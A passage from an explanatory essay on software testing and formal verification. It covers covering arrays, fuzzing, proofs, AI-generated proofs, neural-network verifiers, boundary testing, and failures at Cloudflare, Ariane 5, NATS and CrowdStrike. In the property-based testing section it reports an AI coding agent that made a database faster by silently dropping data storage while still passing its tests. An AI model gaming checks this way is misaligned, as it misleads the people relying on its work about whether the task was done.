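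An array is worth using when each test is slow, for example when it means installing a new configuration for an hour, or when the important values are rare in use. If three independent conditions each hold for one payment in a thousand, all three occur together in live traffic once in a billion payments, but the array includes that combination in its 33 tests.

### How many parameters real faults involve

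Whether covering triples is enough depends on how many parameters must take particular values to trigger a fault. NIST researchers counted these parameters in reported failures of real software. *Combinatorial Software Testing*, an article by the NIST group reprinted in LogiGear Magazine, reports that in one web server about 40 percent of failures needed only a single value, such as a file name over a certain length. Another 30 percent needed two parameters, and almost 90 percent needed three or fewer. Across all the software the group examined, no fault needed more than six. Kuhn (2012) concluded that the popular practice of testing only pairs is not enough, and that the question needed more empirical work.

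This is good evidence for testing combinations of three values before larger ones, but weaker evidence that no fault needs more than six. The data come from failures that somebody noticed and diagnosed. A fault that needs eight particular values at once would appear rarely and be hard to diagnose, so it could easily be missing from the records.

The counts are also limited to the values of inputs and settings. They don't show how many faults depend on timing or how many earlier inputs it takes to trigger a fault, and a covering array doesn't determine which of the 20 orderings of the two payment programs to test. The spending counter that overflows at $21.47 million involves only one parameter, but that parameter is a running total inside the program, which no single payment sets. A tester can add such internal values to the array as extra columns, but only if someone has thought of them.

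Testing small combinations of values is least suited to learned models. A conventional program usually branches on a few values at a time, which may be why any one fault depends on few parameters. A neural network that classifies photographs may combine 150,000 pixel values in every decision, and tiny changes spread over many of them can alter its answer. NIST's figures are not evidence that testing small groups of pixels would find such errors.

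### Random tests, fuzzing, properties and simulation

Testing with random payments drawn from realistic traffic supports the 3/*p* bound on the failure rate but is a poor way to find rare faults. Other kinds of automatic testing search more intensively for faults but don't estimate the failure rate.

Fuzzing tests a program with automatically generated malformed or unexpected inputs. Modern fuzzers start from valid examples, change them at random, and record which parts of the program run. When a changed input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further. If a program checks for a particular four-byte code at the start of a request, random guessing would take about 4.3 billion attempts. But if the program compares one byte at a time and the fuzzer can detect each correct byte, it needs about 256 attempts per byte, or roughly a thousand in total. Fuzzing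 is therefore very good at finding crashes and memory errors in code that reads external data. However, fuzzers usually detect a failure only when the program crashes or hangs, so they can miss errors such as a service approving $130 against a limit of $100.

In property-based testing, the tester writes a rule that should hold for every input, such as "the approved total never exceeds the limit", and a tool generates random inputs to look for a violation. When the tool finds one, it shrinks the example, so a failing sequence of 400 payments might be reduced to two. Because each result is judged against the rule, the tester doesn't need a second program to compute the right answer to every test. However, the tool checks only the rules somebody wrote. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes an AI coding agent that made a database six times faster by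 dropping the requirement to store data. The database passed its tests, but a rule that data must still be there after a restart would probably have caught the change.

Deterministic simulation controls timing, which neither of the other methods does unless the tester builds that in. Engineers run all the servers of a distributed system inside one program, with a simulated clock, network and disks, and a single random seed determines every delay, lost message and crash. The simulator can skip idle periods, so it can produce months' worth of rare events in a night. The same seed reproduces the same run exactly, so a race condition that appeared once in a million runs will recur every time an engineer replays that run.

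The drawback is that every use of the clock, the network or the disk has to go through a layer that the simulator can replace, which is easy to arrange in a new system but hard to add to an old one. A simulator also misses faults caused by misbehaviour that its builders left out, such as a disk that reports a successful write and then loses the data.

### What it would have taken to catch real failures

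Ding Yuan and colleagues at the University of Toronto started from failures that had escaped testing. For *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo et al., 2014), they drew a random sample of 198 severe failures that users had reported in five widely used distributed data systems: Cassandra, HBase, the Hadoop file system, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. They read the reports, logs and code for each failure and reproduced 73 of them. They classed 48 of the failures as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users had lost access or data.

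Seventy-seven percent of the failures required more than one event, and in 88 percent of those, the order of the events mattered. Most of the events were ordinary, such as starting a service, writing a file, losing contact with a machine or changing a setting.

In other respects the failures were simple. Three or fewer events were enough to produce 90 percent of them, which is close to NIST's figure for parameters, although events and parameters differ. Three or fewer machines were enough to produce 98 percent, though the failures had typically occurred on large clusters. Given the right events in the right order, 74 percent were certain to happen whatever the timing. Yuan and colleagues judged that a unit test, a short automated test of one part of a program, could reproduce 77 percent.

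Numbers this small make some of the search feasible again. Yuan and colleagues sorted the triggering events into nine categories, which gives only 9 + 81 + 729 = 819 sequences of up to three categories. A tester could run them all in an afternoon. This count is optimistic because many failures needed a more specific event, such as a write to one particular block of data.

In 92 percent of the catastrophic failures, the software detected a non-fatal error and then handled it wrongly. Bad error handling played a part in only 25 percent of the other failures. One error handler in MapReduce contained a log message and the comment "TODO", and it left jobs hanging on a cluster of 4,000 machines. Another, in the Hadoop file system, was meant to shut a server down if it had the wrong software version, but it responded to any error, so a brief glitch in the controlling server shut down every storage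 server in the cluster.

Trivial mistakes of this kind accounted for 35 percent of the catastrophic failures. In another 23 percent, the handler was so wrong that any test that ran it would have exposed the fault. The two groups together make up 58 percent of the failures, or 28 of the 48. The researchers also wrote Aspirator, a simple program that searches code for the trivial patterns. They estimated that it would have prevented over 30 percent of the catastrophic failures. When they ran it on nine systems, developers fixed or confirmed 143 of the problems it reported.

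Testing of the payment service should begin with the error handlers and work backwards. A tester can list every place where the code responds to a database timeout, a lost connection or a malformed reply, and force each response to run at least once. This takes much less effort than waiting for random faults to trigger the same code.

The study is a limited guide to other systems. Its 58 percent figure comes from 48 failures, so the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, and 21 of the 48 came from HBase. All five systems store or process data, and none of them makes decisions with a learned model. Even when a short test can reproduce a known failure, a tester might not have thought to write it beforehand. This objection is weak for the "TODO" handler but much stronger for the 34 percent of catastrophic failures that involved complex bugs. In one of those, a client computer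 with faulty memory reported nearly every block of data it read as corrupt. The controlling server accepted the reports without checking them and marked good copies as lost for everyone.

### Proof as an alternative to sampling

Every method so far runs the program on only some inputs, but a proof can cover them all. A failed test shows that there exists an input on which the program goes wrong, whereas a proof shows that some property holds for all inputs (Keles, 2026, *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*).

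Model checking is the most mechanical way to find these failures. An engineer describes the system as a set of states and the steps between them, and a program visits every state the system can reach, looking for one that breaks a stated rule. For the two payment programs, it would work through the 20 orderings and print the steps of one of the 18 bad ones. The number of states grows as fast as the number of tests, so engineers usually check a reduced model with two or three servers and a handful of payments. Yuan and colleagues' figures suggest that models this small can still contain most of the failures that matter.

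A mathematical proof can cover every combination without trying each one. Suppose a program must keep approved spending within a daily limit. It keeps a running total that starts each day at zero, approves a payment only if the total plus the new amount is within the limit, and then updates the total. A refusal leaves the total unchanged and an approval keeps it within the limit, so no payment can take it over. This holds for any number of payments, of any size, in any order.

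In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, a person or an AI model writes the argument in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Lorica cites lean-zip, a compression program whose developers proved in Lean that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns exactly the original.

The payment service can break the spending limit even though the argument about the limit is valid. The argument holds only if the program finishes one payment before it reads the total for the next, so it doesn't apply to the interleaved programs. It also holds only for whole numbers that can grow without limit. In the real program, the total overflows at $21.47 million, and the check then passes when it shouldn't. The property is also incomplete, since a service that refused every payment would satisfy it. A programmer can fix these gaps by modelling concurrency and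 32-bit arithmetic and by adding a rule about which payments the service must approve, but has to notice them first.

### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, most software was not proved correct, because writing a precise specification and constructing the proof both took "immense human effort", in the words of *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026). Keles observed in December 2025 that AI was bringing such proofs into the mainstream, and progress over the following year was very fast.

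In February 2026, *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) described how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, developed a correctness proof for part of a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. The researchers gave high-level guidance and reviewed the results. In June, a talk by Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, described an AI-assisted proof about a safety checker for the programming language Move. The proof took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI.

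By autumn, Anthropic's model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem, according to *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026). The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for fuzzing open-source software, and the proofs ran to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). The Russian technology site OpenNET (2026) explained in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* that software converted each existing fuzz test into a formal specification, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the program fail. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the widely used library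 libexpat that let certain inputs overflow a memory buffer.

In November, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to individual machine instructions. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that the proof is more than three million lines long. The proof covers a small program built around one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of Signal's software library (EconoTimes, 2026, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*).

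Both projects proved things about compiled programs, the machine instructions that the processor runs. Keles considers this real progress because the conclusion no longer depends on the compiler being correct. It still depends on a description of how the processor and operating system behave, and on the proof checker. Lean had a soundness bug in 2026, a defect that could let it accept an invalid proof, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends running some further tests on AI-generated Lean code before relying on it. Keles would like engineers to state which properties of which program they have proved instead of talking about "formally verified software". By that standard, the result for the 123 libraries is that they do not fail in the ways the fuzz tests looked for, though they could still return wrong answers.

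Choosing which property to check has become the hard part. For *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) built formal specifications for 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since overtaken, worked alone and produced patches that passed the hidden tests on 85 percent of these tasks. AI auditors then searched for inputs on which each patch behaved differently from the human programmers' fix, and the patches for only 58.2 percent of the tasks passed this audit. Almost a third of the patches that had passed every test therefore failed it. The audit takes the human fix as the standard, and some of the differences may be harmless, but this is still a poor result for test suites that the field uses as a benchmark.

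Ma and colleagues next asked the model to write its own specification and prove its code against it. The success rate on the hidden tests stayed between 84 and 86 percent. When the researchers supplied a correct specification instead, the rate rose to 95 percent. Part of that gain came from learning which functions to change, but supplying the specification still raised the rate about seven points more than identifying those functions alone. The model could write the code and the proofs, but only 56 percent of its specifications passed an audit. The faulty ones usually described some functions correctly but omitted others that the task required, so an incorrect program could satisfy them.

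Attempting a proof can be useful even when the specification is imperfect. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Opus 5.5 to translate one of the company's programs into formal models. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes, some of them for race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus, whose employer sells verification services, accept that the bugs were real but say such a run doesn't yet establish whether the code is correct. That seems right. A payment company could already use this practice to find bugs, but it would still need people to decide what the service should guarantee.

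### Proving properties of neural networks

Neural networks need different tools because their behaviour comes from learned numbers, with few steps that a programmer could reason about. Many networks consist of units that compute a weighted sum and then apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so each unit is either on (positive) or off (zero). For any one pattern of on and off units, the whole network is a linear formula and easy to analyse, but *n* units have up to 2ⁿ patterns.

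Verifiers avoid checking most of the patterns individually by computing bounds on the output. For example, an engineer might want to prove that a tiny network with output ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) never exceeds 1.5 when *x* is between −1 and 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so a first estimate puts the output between 0 and 2, which is too loose to prove the claim. The verifier then splits the problem at *x* = 0. One of the terms is zero in each half, so the output is at most 1, which proves the claim. Real verifiers use tighter bounds and keep splitting wherever those bounds are too loose. In the worst case, every extra split doubles the work.

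Better methods probably won't make neural network verifiers fast on every network. One set of problems in the yearly competition for these tools consists of random 3-SAT puzzles, each encoded as a small ReLU network. A 3-SAT puzzle asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions, and the network can produce a certain output exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. Computer scientists have spent decades looking for such a method, and most believe that none exists.

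Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Thirteen tools entered the ranking, compared with eight teams that took part a year earlier, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The networks ranged from about 100 learned parameters to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems in the main track, either proving the property or finding a counterexample. Vibecheck, whose developers had an AI model write the code, came second with 3,108.

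The method is most useful on one of the older sets of problems, which concerns an aircraft collision-avoidance system made of 45 networks. Each network has 300 units and only five inputs, such as the position of the other aircraft. With so few inputs, engineers can state a rule for a whole region of the sky and try to prove that the networks follow it.

For image classifiers, the usual property is much more modest. It is that the network's answer for one picture stays the same when every pixel changes by a small amount, such as two steps on a scale of 255. Even that can be slow to prove. The competition's organisers describe 60,000 such checks on six networks trained to be easy to verify. In 2,994 of them (5 percent), the best tool ran for 1,000 seconds without an answer. The guarantee also covers fewer pictures than the network gets right. One of the six networks classified 83.5 percent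 of its test pictures correctly, but the verifier could prove the answer stable for only 66 percent.

Verifiers contain bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a counterexample they had claimed. The winner did this once, and an early, unfinished tool did it 955 times. The organisers often don't know the right answer, so they rely partly on disagreements between tools and could miss an error that every tool shared. They hope eventually to require a checkable proof with every claim that a property holds. Many of the algorithms also assume that the network computes with exact numbers, but a real computer rounds at every step, so in borderline cases the running network may not behave as proved.

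Engineers might be able to prove some properties of the payment service's fraud model, for instance that raising the amount of a payment while changing nothing else never lowers its risk score. The competition already includes properties of that form for other networks. Engineers could run these checks before release, when 1,000 seconds per check is acceptable. They could not prove that the model recognises fraud. That proof would need a formula that separates fraudulent payments from honest ones, and the service uses a learned model because nobody can write one.

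## Testing the limits written into code and configuration

The payment service's spending counter is correct for totals up to $21,474,836.47 but wrong if the total is one cent higher. Programs have many limits like this, some chosen by designers and others set by how computers store numbers, lists and dates. Boundary-value analysis means choosing tests close to these limits, where programmers make mistakes most often.

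A tester first divides the possible inputs into ranges within which the program should treat every value the same way, then tests values at and next to the ends of each range. If a service accepts payments of up to $1 million, the tester tries $999,999.99, $1,000,000.00 and $1,000,000.01. If the programmer wrote "less than" instead of "less than or equal to", the service will refuse a payment of exactly $1 million, and no other amount will reveal the mistake.

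In *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus*, Hamburg and Roman (2025) counted how many slips of this sort the tests catch. They took a rule that a login name needs at least six characters and wrote ten versions of it, each with the wrong comparison sign. Testing names of five and six characters exposes eight of the ten, and adding names of four and seven characters exposes the other two. One of these two rejects every name longer than six characters, so almost any ordinary login would expose it as well. The other rejects only names of exactly five characters, so a tester will notice it only by trying a name shorter than five.

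A test at the limit can't reveal a fault if a correct program and a faulty one give the same answer there. In another of Hamburg and Roman's examples, a bank charges 1 percent of each trade, with a minimum of €1, rounded to the nearest cent. The rule changes at €100, but trades of €100.00 and €100.01 both cost €1.00 whichever part of the rule the program applies. The tester has to use trades of €99.49, where 1 percent rounds to €0.99, and €100.50, where it rounds to €1.01.

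### Limits that nobody wrote down

Boundary-value analysis starts from a specification. Nobody specified that spending totals must stay below $21.47 million, so a tester using this method has no reason to try that value. Automated tools have the same weakness. *DSpec2Test* (2026) describes a test generator that takes its limits from the written constraints on a program. Where a number has no written limit, the tool tries −100 and 100, but the counter overflows at a value about 21 million times larger than 100.

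Hamburg and Roman also advise testers to separate possible inputs from impossible ones, for which nobody needs to specify the program's behaviour. Their example of an impossible input is text with a negative length. In practice, engineers also treat a value as impossible when it has merely never occurred.

A tester can look for unrecorded limits by watching how the program behaves. *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (2020) proposed this for software whose specification is incomplete or missing. Tools built on the idea compare nearly identical inputs and flag pairs whose outputs differ sharply. One more cent of spending normally raises the counter by one cent, but at the overflow it lowers the counter by almost $43 million. A tool would flag that pair if it tried totals that large and could read the counter. People still have to interpret the results, as Akbarova, Dobslaw and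 Feldt point out in *Understanding on the Edge* (2026), because a sharp change is often what the designers intended.

Language models now write many tests, and these tests also tend to miss unusual values. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined 14,320 tests that four models wrote for complex Java functions. The tests that ran included both true and false in more than 93 percent of the cases where those values applied. They included a missing value in only 35 percent, an empty one in 39 percent and a negative one in 24 percent. The actual figures may be somewhat higher, since the analysis could not determine 29 percent of the inputs. The tests detected only about one in ten of the changes the researchers made to error-handling code. This gap is serious because many of the catastrophic failures studied by Yuan and colleagues began in error handlers. For AI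 agents, *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes measuring how many extreme values, such as an empty list or a text of maximum length, the test runs have passed to each of an agent's tools.

Unrecorded limits tend to be of a few common kinds, so a tester can search for each kind in turn.

| Kind of limit | Assumption in the payment service | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Size cap | The fraud rules file holds at most 1,000 rules | Load files with 999, 1,000 and 1,001 rules |
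| Numeric overflow | A day's spending fits in the counter | Take a total one cent past $21,474,836.47 |
| Matching counts | Sender and receiver agree that a record has 30 fields | Send 29 and 31 fields, and use every field |
| Uniqueness | A transaction number identifies one payment | Send two payments with the same number |
| Empty value | The list of stolen cards has entries | Load an empty list |
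| Clock | Every day has 24 hours and time moves forward | Simulate days of 23 and 25 hours and a clock that jumps back |

The empty list is particularly dangerous because the service keeps running. It checks each card against the list, finds no match and approves the payment. Clocks can overflow too. A program that counts seconds from the start of 1970 in the same type of variable as the spending counter will exceed that variable's maximum value on 19 January 2038.

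### Cloudflare's file with too many rows

Cloudflare runs a network between websites and their visitors that speeds up traffic and filters out attacks. On 18 November 2025, many people who tried to reach its customers' sites got an error page. Prince (2025) described the causes the same day in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*.

Each request passes through a program called a proxy. One module of the proxy uses a learned model to score how likely the request is to come from a bot (an automated program), and customers can block requests based on the score. The model needs a file that lists its features, the request traits it uses. Bots change tactics quickly, so Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to every machine in its network.

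The file's contents came from a database query that listed the columns of a particular table. Cloudflare keeps the underlying data in a database called r0, and users reach it through another called default. Until that day, a query of this kind listed only the columns in default. At 11:05 UTC, engineers deployed a permissions change, intended to improve security and reliability, that also made the columns in r0 visible. Because the query named the table but not the database, it now returned columns from both, which filled the file with duplicates.

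The file normally listed about 60 features. To save time, the proxy reserved memory for them in advance, up to a cap of 200. Prince doesn't say how many features the faulty file listed, but it was over 200, so the list must have more than tripled. The proxy checked the size against the cap and correctly returned an error. The code that received the error used an instruction called "unwrap", which takes the result if there is one and otherwise halts the running task. Programmers use it where they believe an error cannot happen. The task halted, and visitors got an error page.

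For a while the network kept recovering and failing again. The permissions change was reaching the database cluster gradually, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on a part that already had the change, so every five minutes the whole network received either a good file or a bad one. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) records that the same request to the same service might succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45. Internal faults rarely behave like that, and Cloudflare's staff at first suspected an attack. Once every database machine had the change, every file was bad and the failure became constant. Engineers stopped the automatic file updates and sent out an old file by hand, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

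Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its proxy at the time. The new version returned errors. The old one kept running but could not compute bot scores properly, so it gave every request a score of zero. Customers on the old version who blocked bots by score turned away large numbers of human visitors, while those who didn't use the scores noticed nothing.

Loading a file with 201 features into a test copy of the new proxy would have exposed the fault in a few minutes. Prince doesn't explain why nobody did this. Probably nobody expected an oversized file, because Cloudflare wrote the file itself and was using less than a third of the cap. The first remedy Prince listed was to check the company's own configuration files as strictly as input from users.

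### Identical backups that failed together

A wide margin had also reassured the engineers of the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight on 4 June 1996. Two identical computers, one active and one on standby, measured the rocket's orientation and movement using practically the same software as on Ariane 4. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a routine that converted a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer, whose maximum value is 32,767. The number depended on horizontal velocity, which Ariane 5 built up five times faster than Ariane 4. When the number grew too large, the standby computer shut down, and the active one followed about 0.05 seconds later. The active computer then output a diagnostic pattern, which the rocket's main computer treated as flight data. The main computer swung the engine nozzles to correct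 a deviation that had never happened.

The routine aligned the instruments on the launch pad and served no purpose in flight. It kept running for 40 seconds after lift-off only because Ariane 4 had needed that to cope with a late pause in the countdown. Engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow in such conversions and had protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload under 80 percent. They reasoned that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep those values in range, but for the velocity variable this was true only on Ariane 4.

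Engineers could have found the fault on the ground by feeding the computer simulated signals for Ariane 5's planned trajectory. They didn't run this test because the project's partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the computer's specification. Full simulations of the flight used the trajectory, but with software models in place of the two computers. The project team left out the real computers because it considered them already qualified and because the test signals were not precise enough for checking navigation. The board accepted the technical arguments but thought a less accurate simulation with the real equipment would have been better.

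The standby computer was meant to cover random hardware failures. It did not protect against the overflow, a common-mode failure, because it ran the same software on the same data.

The same thing happened to British air traffic control on 28 August 2023, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). NATS, which controls aircraft over the UK, used software to work out where each flight would enter and leave UK airspace. The software received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, had added extra waypoints to the route, as it routinely does. The software accepted a waypoint as the exit only if the airline's original plan also contained it. It rejected two candidates for this reason and came to DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan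 did contain DVL, but there it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

The exit from UK airspace now came long before the entry, so the software disconnected itself. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too, all within about 20 seconds. Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, while the software processed about 800 in a busy hour. The Civil Aviation Authority estimated that the failure affected over 700,000 passengers and others.

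Over 3,000 waypoints worldwide share their codes with others, and NATS's design document had required the software to handle duplicates. The supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, left the necessary logic out of the software. A test using a flight plan with the same code before UK entry and after UK exit could have exposed the omission. Both companies told the review panel that, before the system went live, nobody could reasonably have foreseen the combination of conditions that caused the failure. They have a point, because the failure needed four conditions at once, and a simple test with a duplicated code might have passed. But the panel expected the two companies' tests to confirm that the software did what the design document required, and a tester who started from that requirement would have had good reason to vary the positions of the duplicates.

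NATS also pointed out that the system had processed over 15 million plans without meeting this scenario. By the 3/*p* rule, that excludes only failure rates above one in five million, and the system handled about five million plans every 20 months. The total also appears to combine plans processed by two different programs. Frequentis Comsoft had largely rewritten the software in 2021, and tests in June 2024 showed that the 2018 version would have passed the faulty result to staff and carried on with the next plan. It would have done so because of a check that NATS hadn't known about and that the rewrite had dropped.

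A backup that still ran the 2018 version would therefore not have failed on this flight plan, but it would have lacked changes that UK airspace had since required. NATS uses differently written software for its most critical systems, such as radar and radio, but considers it too expensive for flight plans. Different software can also fail on the same input, as both versions of Cloudflare's proxy did when they mishandled the same file.

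### CrowdStrike's twenty-first field

CrowdStrike's security software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a crash brings down the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a faulty configuration file that crashed more than 8 million Windows systems, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

The file contained patterns for recognising a type of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a definition allowed these patterns to refer to 21 fields of data, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. For months this caused no failure, because every pattern had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never needed to read that field. One of the new patterns had a specific value there, so the program tried to read a twenty-first item from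 a list of 20, reached memory it was not allowed to use, and crashed the system.

CrowdStrike needed to test a pattern with a specific value in the twenty-first field, but all 12 of its automated test cases for this type of pattern had a wildcard there. Staff had chosen the test data by hand to represent expected use, and nobody had made sure that the tests exercised every field. The company now requires a test with a specific value in each field. In covering-array terms, this is coverage of single parameters, which is the weakest level.

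CrowdStrike also ran each new file through a validator before release. The validator approved the file that caused the crashes because it relied on the same 21-field definition and did not check how many fields the program actually supplied. A checker that takes its assumptions from the same source as the data can fail along with the system it protects, as an identical backup can.

### Finding and testing the assumptions

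Engineers can reduce the risk of failures like these by first listing the assumptions in their code. The Ariane board recommended identifying every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it would receive, and checking the range of every internal variable. Much of this work means searching the code for fixed-size lists, conversions between number formats, lookups that work only if there is exactly one result, and instructions such as "unwrap". For each entry, engineers should record what keeps the value within its limit. "We use only 60 of 200" gives current usage but no reason it should stay there. Had Ariane's engineers done this, they would have had to write that the rocket could not gain horizontal velocity too quickly, and someone who knew the new trajectory might have objected.

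The next step is to validate data from inside the company as if a stranger had sent it. For the payment service's file of fraud rules, a program could check that the file isn't empty, contains no duplicates, stays under the cap and is close in size to the previous one. It should then load the file into a spare copy of the software the live servers run, to test how that software handles it. These checks delay each update by perhaps a few seconds, and they will sometimes reject a good file, which leaves the service with old rules while thieves change their methods. But wrongly rejecting a file does much less damage than accepting one that stops every server.

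Engineers must also decide what the software does when a limit is exceeded. If a file is too large, the service could keep the previous file, load only the first 1,000 rules or stop. Keeping the previous file is usually best, because it worked a few minutes ago. In every case, errors must be reported in a form that other programs can't process as valid data. Cloudflare's old proxy sent out zeros that looked like real scores, when it could have marked the scores as missing. Ariane's main computer steered the rocket using a diagnostic pattern as if it were flight data.

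Finally, a tester has to push the system past every limit on the list and confirm that it behaves as planned. No list will be complete, so the system also needs a planned response to unforeseen errors. The panel on the air traffic failure wanted NATS to ensure its software could survive any processing error, not just those caused by duplicate waypoints. Fuzzing can test such a response, and CrowdStrike began fuzzing this part of its software after the crash.

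### Failing open or failing closed

When a check cannot run, a system can fail open, letting activity through unchecked, or fail closed, blocking it. Cloudflare's new proxy failed closed, though nobody had planned this. During the outage, some customers chose to let traffic through unchecked by redirecting visitors to their own servers. ThousandEyes observed that this restored their sites but removed Cloudflare's services, including its bot protection.

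For the payment service, failing open can be cheaper than refusing payments when the fraud check is down. Suppose the check is down for ten minutes, and the service receives six million payments averaging $50, worth $300 million in total. If fraudulent payments make up 0.2 percent of the value, approving them all lets through $600,000 of fraud. Refusing them all sends customers away, and shops lose $15 million if the lost profit is 5 percent of the value. On these invented figures, failing open is cheaper until fraud reaches 5 percent of the value, 25 times its usual level.

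Fraud could reach that level if thieves learned of the failure, and the problem is worse if they can cause it. If a malformed request crashes the check for that one payment and the service then approves it, any thief who discovers this can get every payment approved. The service should therefore fail closed when the fault lies in a single request. When the whole check is down, it might approve small payments and refuse large ones, which keeps most shops trading and limits the loss on each payment.

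Failing closed is the better choice when a wrong output could do far more harm than a missing one. NATS defended its shutdown on these grounds. Controllers rely on flight data to keep aircraft apart, and the software could not distinguish one bad plan from many. Controllers also had up to four hours of stored flight data, and the review found no safety incidents directly caused by the failure. Failing closed served its safety purpose, at a total cost of perhaps £75 million to £100 million.

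The panel still thought the system should have been able to set the bad plan aside and carry on, failing closed for one flight instead of the whole country. The supplier objected that later messages amend earlier ones, so a missing plan could corrupt the updates that follow it. The software could have prevented this by holding back every message about that flight for staff to deal with. It could also have counted the bad plans and shut down only if several failed in quick succession.

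Failing closed is dangerous when the system cannot safely stop. A rocket in flight needs continuous orientation data, and shutting down both computers that supplied it on Ariane 5 made the rocket's loss certain. The inquiry board recommended never allowing a sensor to stop sending its best estimate. Other systems can put off the choice between failing open and failing closed by using their last good data. Cloudflare calls this "fail stale" and has since made it its first option.

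## Handling inputs a learned model was not trained on

An engineer can find the limits of the size caps and counters in the last section by reading the code. A learned model's operating envelope is implicit in its training data, which contain many examples of some inputs and few or none of others, and no number in the program marks where the well-covered region ends.

Outside that region the model still returns an answer, in the usual format and often with great confidence. Suppose a very simple fraud model looks only at the amount of a payment, *a* dollars, and computes the probability of fraud as

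1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where *z* = (*a* − 500)/100.

The fraud model was trained on payments of up to $1,000. At $1,000, *z* is 5 and the model's probability of fraud is 99.3 percent. At $3,000, *z* is 25 and the probability is only about one part in 72 billion below 100 percent, although the training data included no payments that large. Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that many ReLU neural networks behave similarly. As almost any input is scaled up, the network's confidence approaches 100 percent.

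### New kinds of input, drift and rare combinations

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the model's training data. Some are of an entirely new kind, such as payments by AI agents when a fraud model's training records predate such agents. These agents may shop at hours and speeds that used to suggest theft.

Drift is more gradual. Prices rise, customers change their habits, and thieves change their methods. Each payment may look normal on its own, so engineers detect drift by comparing large groups of payments. If 4 percent of the training payments were over $200 and 6 percent of this week's are, the difference is clear across millions of payments.

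An input can also combine familiar features in an unfamiliar way. The 34 yes-or-no facts about a payment can combine in 17 billion ways. The service handles about 315 billion payments a year, enough to cover each combination 18 times if they were spread evenly. But real payments cluster heavily in the common combinations, so most of the others never occur in training, and the model has to extrapolate to them.

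### How detectors work

An out-of-distribution detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and flags any that score above a threshold. The detectors that need the least computation use the model's own confidence. A classifier produces a raw score for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities. Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 give the top answer 94 percent, while scores of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9 give it only 39 percent. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed in 2016 that inputs with a low top probability should be flagged. This adds almost no computation, but it would miss the $3,000 payment because the model is almost certain of its answer.

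Other detectors measure how far a new input is from the training examples. A neural network converts each input into a list of internal numbers, called its representation, before it computes an answer. The detector compares the new input's representation with those of the training examples, dividing each difference by how much that number normally varies. If one number typically varies by 1 and another by 10, a difference of 5 in each becomes 5 and 0.5, for a combined distance of √(5² + 0.5²), or about 5.02. This method can fail because a network learns to discard information that doesn't help with its task. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Yucen Lily Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network trained to tell cats from dogs, which may confidently misclassify an aeroplane that happens to have some feature separating the two animals.

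A third method is to train several models from different random starting points and compare their outputs. The models tend to agree where training data are plentiful and disagree where they are scarce, so a payment that five models score between 2 and 4 percent is probably familiar, and one they score anywhere from 5 to 90 percent probably isn't. Running five models takes about five times the computing power. The models also share their training data and usually their design, so they can agree on a wrong answer, much as separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs.

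### How well detectors perform

The detection rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that it flags by mistake. Both depend on the threshold, the score above which the detector flags an input. Researchers use the AUROC to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50 percent and perfect separation gives 100 percent.

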